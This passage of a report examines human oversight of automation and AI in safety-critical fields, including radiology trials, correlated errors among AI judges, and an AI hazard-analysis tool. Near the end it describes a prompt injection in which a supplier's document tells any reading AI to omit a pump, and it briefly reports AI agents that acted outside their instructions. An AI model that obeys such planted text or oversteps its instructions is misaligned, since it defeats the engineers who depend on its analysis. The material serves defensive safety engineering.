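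Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner again. If the plant starts to swing under his control, he can't easily tell whether the equipment has failed or he misjudged his last action. He also needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has already gone wrong.

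The operator may also know too little about what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such time. At Three Mile Island, the staff made their first serious mistake within minutes.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because he has no good basis for judging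 which of its decisions to accept.

She also worried that the supervisors of her time relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Laura de Sousa Oliveira has much the same worry about students who use AI before they have learned the work.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote that it leads people to act on wrong recommendations, or to fail to act because the system gave no warning. Complacency is a related problem in which people check an automated system too rarely, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions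 don't prevent automation bias.

People can also trust AI too little. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, about algorithm aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. A reviewer who rejects everything is no more useful than one who accepts everything, so counting how often people overrule an AI doesn't show how well they check it.

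### Experiments with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, examines an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023 on how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

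| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment probably doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use.

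A lower error rate would make the problem harder to see, though. If the very experienced readers responded the same way to an AI that was wrong in only 5% of cases, their overall accuracy would be about 80.5%, less than two points below their accuracy when the AI was right. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would hardly notice that its experts missed more than half of the AI's errors.

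In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

Experience seemed to protect readers from the AI's mistakes in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With only 30 readings in each group, the study can't rule out a smaller effect on the experts.

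Both studies are about wrong suggestions. For a safety engineer, an omission is often worse, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

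AI assistance can make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes and still reduce the total number of misses. Suppose an AI overlooks 10 of every 100 cancers and readers confirm all the others. Readers who found 71% of the overlooked cancers would miss about three, and readers who found 39% would miss about six. A reader without AI who found 71% of all cancers would miss 29. These experiments therefore can't show whether AI makes a whole service safer.

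### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden measured the effect of AI support on a whole screening service. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The analysis excluded 19 of them, leaving groups of 53,043 and 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

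*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes software that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The main question was whether this led to more interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

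| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, defined as no more than a 20% increase in interval cancers. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was within the limit but did not prove that the AI lowered the number.

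Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, as interval cancers. That is about seven extra cancers found for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* sees a genuine benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

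MASAI doesn't show that radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because it measured the combined results of radiologists and AI. In Norwegian records, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rules, the other 13% would have gone to a single radiologist, who would presumably have known that the software had not rated them as high-risk. Some such cancers may well have been missed in Sweden. If so, better detection of other cancers made up for it, at least judging by the interval cancers.

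This trial is much stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments because it was large, randomised and run in an ordinary screening programme. But screening handles thousands of similar cases a year, and the outcomes are known within two years, whereas an error in a reactor's safety analysis might not come to light for decades.

### Whether skill fades with routine use

Colonoscopy allows a test of Bainbridge's claim about lost skill. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI that marks possible growths on the screen raised this share from 36.7% to 44.7%.

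*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once they had the AI, the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

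The difference is probably not due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long the doctors took to inspect the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

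The results on AI days are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, although this difference could be due to chance. An earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about 20%, which would have brought the rate to about 34%. So either the doctors were less thorough even with the AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were examined, so they could not fully check the second explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

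*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three periods, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
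|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group changed significantly after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. A small loss is possible, but one as large as the loss in Poland is unlikely. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A few of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

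Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the AI on other days, and that the effect disappears once the AI is gone. A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. Three years of extra practice could have masked a loss here too.

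Together, these studies are weak evidence that AI erodes a skill people keep using. All these doctors either kept examining patients without AI or went back to doing so within months. Bainbridge was concerned about people who rarely do the work themselves, and a reactor operator may spend a whole career without handling a real emergency.

### When a person and an AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the gains were larger in tasks that involved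 creating something, such as text.

An AI that outperforms physicians can still fail to help them, as in a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians had asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

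Sánchez proposes that the benefit depends on how easily a person can check the output. If software marks a spot on an image, the doctor can check it by looking at the spot. If a language model gives a fluent diagnosis, checking it takes almost as much reasoning as making one. This is a plausible reason why AI did well in MASAI and poorly with the written cases, though nobody has tested it directly. Checking a hazard list or a licensing chapter is more like checking a written diagnosis.

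Where the AI is better, it could be right for people to step aside if all errors in the task are about equally serious. In safety work, though, a person who makes the average result slightly worse may still be worth having if she catches the one error that would cause an accident. The experiments in the meta-analysis pool ordinary errors, so they provide little evidence about how often people catch the rare, serious ones.

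NASA's 2025 review found little evidence from safety documents. The closest experiment is again medical. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because all the physicians had taken it.

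A review of AI-written text normally shows only the errors that the reviewers found. For example, medical experts judged 56% of GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate, but these figures don't show how many errors the experts missed.

### Arrangements that keep the check real

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's result is one way to protect them from its influence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had been suspicious. Two radiologists and the AI together did better than two radiologists alone. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, so independent judgement need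 not require more radiologists than the usual method.

The study shows that having radiologists judge first works, but it did not test whether this works better than showing them the AI's marks while they read. The arrangement also can't prevent someone from deferring to the AI in the later discussion. In hazard analysis, the equivalent is for engineers to write their own list of hazards before they see the AI's.

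Planted errors could show how well people check AI's work. Airport security services already do something similar, projecting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A nuclear company could plant mistakes in AI-written chapters, as long as it removed them afterwards, but it would need a fairly large number. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors might still miss up to about 15% in the long run. Showing a miss rate below 1% would require catching all of 300.

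Bainbridge advised against raising a computer's apparent failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. The experiments that gave doctors deliberately wrong advice measured how easily it misled them, but not whether people become more careful after being shown an error they missed. Planted errors are therefore well established in research as a way to measure checking, but whether they improve it still needs a proper test.

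To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The more reliable the automation is, the more training operators need, because they get less practice on the job.

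The Polish doctors regularly practiced without AI, which was off on some days, but their unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused the fall, that practice was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and did not get worse. Only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unaided practice could show how much they need.

Explanations are a popular safeguard, but there is less evidence that they work. Many systems give reasons for an answer or highlight the parts of an image that influenced it. Sánchez notes that developers often produce these explanations after the system has answered, using methods that can contradict each other about the same answer. A persuasive explanation can raise a reviewer's trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

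Some errors are invisible to any individual reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall record. Finding such errors requires collecting results across many cases, which is feasible for hospitals but much harder for equipment that rarely has to act.

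Designers can also make errors easier to see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. When people must check a computer's decisions, she wanted it to work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient. She thought human checking was useless for failures that develop within seconds. A plant that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and she concluded that nobody should build it if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

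## New kinds of failure when safeguards depend on AI

Defence in depth relies on several safeguards that don't fail together. An AI that does well when engineers test it alone can still weaken this arrangement. It may fail at the same time as the other safeguards, or cause an accident by acting when it shouldn't.

### How a shared cause defeats several safeguards

Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against overheating, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, such as a faulty thermometer they all rely on. That cause occurs once in every 1,000 times the plant needs the safeguards, and when it does, having three gives no more protection than having one.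 Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of each one's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

When safeguards can fail from a shared cause, adding a third makes simultaneous failure of all of them only about 7% less likely, and adding a fourth makes almost no further difference. Cutting the fraction of failures due to the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth would make simultaneous failure of all three about ten times less likely.

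AI could easily give several safeguards a shared cause of failure without anyone noticing. If a company uses one language model to list a plant's hazards, draft its safety chapter and review the draft, these three safeguards are not independent, because one flaw in the model could affect them all.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Some software engineers hoped to avoid shared failures by having several people write the same program separately and using the answer most of the programs gave. This method assumes that the programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

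Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Fewer than one of the million cases would have been expected to make three or more programs fail together. There were 704 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

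About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero or 180 degrees but not both. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest and got very similar answers. Some parts of a problem are probably harder than others, and people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

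The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than it should be in theory, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 predicted. The most common shared fault was again in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages, written with models from different companies,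 had this fault.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that failed on 10,469 cases. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting corrects a mistake only when most of the programs don't share it, so the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases.

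### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models can also fail together because, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), companies train them on overlapping public text, often derive them from common base models, and evaluate them on the same tests.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers would tempt people too. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

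When AI models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that had to say which of two answers was better. They converted the overlap between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

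n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. This table gives the results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy of each | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller models that anyone can download | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
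| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Suppose a safeguard uses one model to check another, and each errs on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, the second would miss 8% of the first one's errors. At 7.7 times that rate, it would miss about 60%.

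Using models from different companies hardly helped, because leading models shared about as many errors across companies as the Gemini models shared with each other. Adding smaller models made the errors more independent but also more frequent. The mixed group did worse than the three leading models on this set of questions and better on another, where it scored 71% against their 68%. Adding a different judge is worthwhile only if that judge is also reasonably good.

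Measuring models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and all 67 got the same 5.2% wrong. The overlap between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them. If it holds up, no vote among these models could be right on more than 94.8% of such problems.

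These results matter for plans to have one AI review what another has written, as the Energy Department intends for licensing documents. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading less accurate models overrates them, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. An AI reviewer could approve an incorrect safety limit for the same reason. But all these tests used questions with known answers, and nobody has yet measured how often different models miss the same hazard in a real plant.

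### The Boeing 737 MAX

A safeguard can also fail by acting when it should do nothing. The best-known recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not involve AI. Its engines were larger and mounted higher than the previous model's, and in some conditions its nose tended to rise too far. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that Boeing therefore added MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down.

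MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, this sensor wrongly reported a high angle on two aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), Boeing had designed MCAS to use only one of the two such sensors on every 737 MAX, against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the US aviation regulator.

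Disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it could have switched itself off when they disagreed. Engineers had already used this approach on the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. Knight and Leveson write that the system disconnected if the programs disagreed for long enough, and the crew could still fly and land safely using other procedures.

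The sensor was one of several causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including gaps in the aircraft's maintenance log. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. As at Three Mile Island, the crew had to deal with a fault without a clear view of what the machine was doing.

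Adding a safeguard can therefore raise the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard prevents one crash per 10 million flights. A faulty sensor triggers it wrongly once in 100,000 flights, and the pilots fail to recover from one in 50 of these events. The safeguard then causes one crash per 5 million flights, twice as many as it prevents. An AI that is excellent at spotting real emergencies could still have this effect, because ordinary flights far outnumber emergencies and it can act wrongly on any of them. An AI safeguard also shares the weakness of MCAS if all its information comes through one feed, no matter how many models examine the data.

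In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had acted outside their instructions during an evaluation. An AI used as a safeguard could therefore do harm by acting in ways nobody asked for, so engineers need to use controls it cannot change to limit what it can do.

### A hazard analysis of an AI safety tool

An AI that only helps with the analysis can still leave a hazard without a safeguard, though it cannot push an aircraft's nose down. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Samuel Tetteh and colleagues, applied STPA to an AI STPA assistant, which takes a description of a system and writes out its hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints. The controllers in this case are the language model, the automatic checks on its output, the part that compares several models, the gate that releases reports, and the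 engineer. The table lists the main hazards that Tetteh and colleagues found and the constraint they proposed for each.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The tool calls the model and keeps no record of it | Log every call, with the step, the model and enough information to reconstruct the question and answer |
| The model or its version changes silently between runs | Record the exact model and version for each step, and fix the version |
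| The rules that guide the model change without a record | Record which rules governed each run, with a digital fingerprint of their text |
| The comparison of models reports total disagreement because they use different names for the same thing | Match findings by meaning instead of by exact wording |
| The tool releases a report that has failed its checks | Block the release until the report passes, unless an engineer gives a written reason |
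| Someone has tampered with the system description so that it steers the analysis | Treat the description as data, ignore any instructions inside it, and report them to the engineer |

Suppose a hazard list made with an AI model omits a relief valve, and the call to the model wasn't logged. After an accident, investigators couldn't tell whether the model had missed the valve, had never received the page that described it, or had listed it before someone deleted the entry. To prevent another accident, they would need to know which of these happened.

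An unannounced update makes earlier tests of the tool less useful, and it can also create a common cause of failure on a much larger scale. Engineers at different plants have different blind spots, but if many plants use the same hosted model, an update can give all of them the same new blind spot on the same day. Tetteh and colleagues record the model version, but they say that companies can change a hosted model without notice. Their records make it possible to detect a change but not to prevent it.

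A tampered description is the most serious hazard, because it involves an attacker. A supplier's document might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to leave the supplier's pump out of the analysis. Asking three models instead of one may not help, because all three would read the same instruction. Ignoring planted instructions is also the hardest constraint to enforce, because it depends partly on the model, whereas ordinary code can log calls and block reports. Tetteh and colleagues therefore also want checks on where a description came from and whether anyone has altered it.

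Tetteh and colleagues tested their rules by writing 20 requests meant to make the tool misbehave, for instance by inventing a safety standard. The tool's average score for safe behaviour rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 when its instructions included 21 working rules. Eight further principles, which contain the constraints in the table, made no measurable difference to this score. They had expected this because those principles govern records and releases. They wrote the scoring rules themselves, and no practising safety engineer has independently scored the same answers.

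Tetteh and colleagues also report that two stronger models "recovered" all eight principles when they analysed the tool's own design, but those models had the principles in their instructions. Two weaker models that were not given the principles raised an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, which is stronger evidence. Most of these hazards are therefore fairly easy to find once somebody thinks of analysing the tool.

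### When AI adds a different kind of check

People share blind spots too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, and at Three Mile Island a whole shift lacked the same piece of training. A language model has been trained on far more accident reports than any engineer has read, and it doesn't get tired, so it might well flag something that everyone on a team has overlooked.

In forecasting at least, people's errors are less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Engineers who trained together at one company probably make more similar errors than a crowd of forecasters, but the gap between people and models is large. This suggests that pairing people with an AI will often give more independence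 than pairing two AIs.

An AI adds to an existing safety check by catching hazards that the check misses. Suppose engineers overlook 10% of a plant's hazards and an AI overlooks 40%. If their misses are independent, 4% of the hazards get past both. If the AI overlooks 80% of the hazards that the engineers overlook, because those are the obscure ones, 8% get past both. The AI still helps a little, provided the engineers work as carefully as before. If they become less careful and overlook 15%, and the AI still misses 80% of those, 12% get past both, which is more than the 10% the engineers originally missed on their own.

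An AI adds a real check when its errors differ from those of the existing safeguards, it supplements rather than replaces them, and its false alarms do little harm. Keeping that harm small is easy if the AI adds items to a hazard list, but much harder if it can shut down a reactor or steer an aircraft.

Using models from different developers does not reliably make their errors different. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) tested six arrangements in which some models proposed verdicts on factual claims and others audited them. Auditors from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the models they audited than auditors from the same family did. The largest gain, ten percentage points, came when the two stages' errors overlapped least, and the smallest, three points, when they overlapped most. Six arrangements are too few to establish a general rule.

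Engineers can measure the difference by giving the AI and the existing safeguard the same cases with known answers and counting the cases both get wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a result in which combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent, and recommends remeasuring the overlap whenever a model is updated. A large shared cause shows up quickly. In the chemical plant example, two safeguards that share a tenth of their failures would fail together about three times in 3,000 trials.

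Small overlaps between two safeguards' failures are much harder to rule out than large ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. By the 3/n rule, it would take three million trials without a joint failure to show that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million times.

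For the rarest failures, then, any argument that the safeguards are independent has to rest on how they work. Two language models that read the same documents can fail together in many ways, while a language model and the simple backup on the chemical tank, which cuts the heating at 143°C, can fail together in very few. Deposits in the cooling pipes don't affect the model, and a misleading document doesn't affect the backup, as long as the backup has its own thermometer and the AI cannot change the backup's settings.
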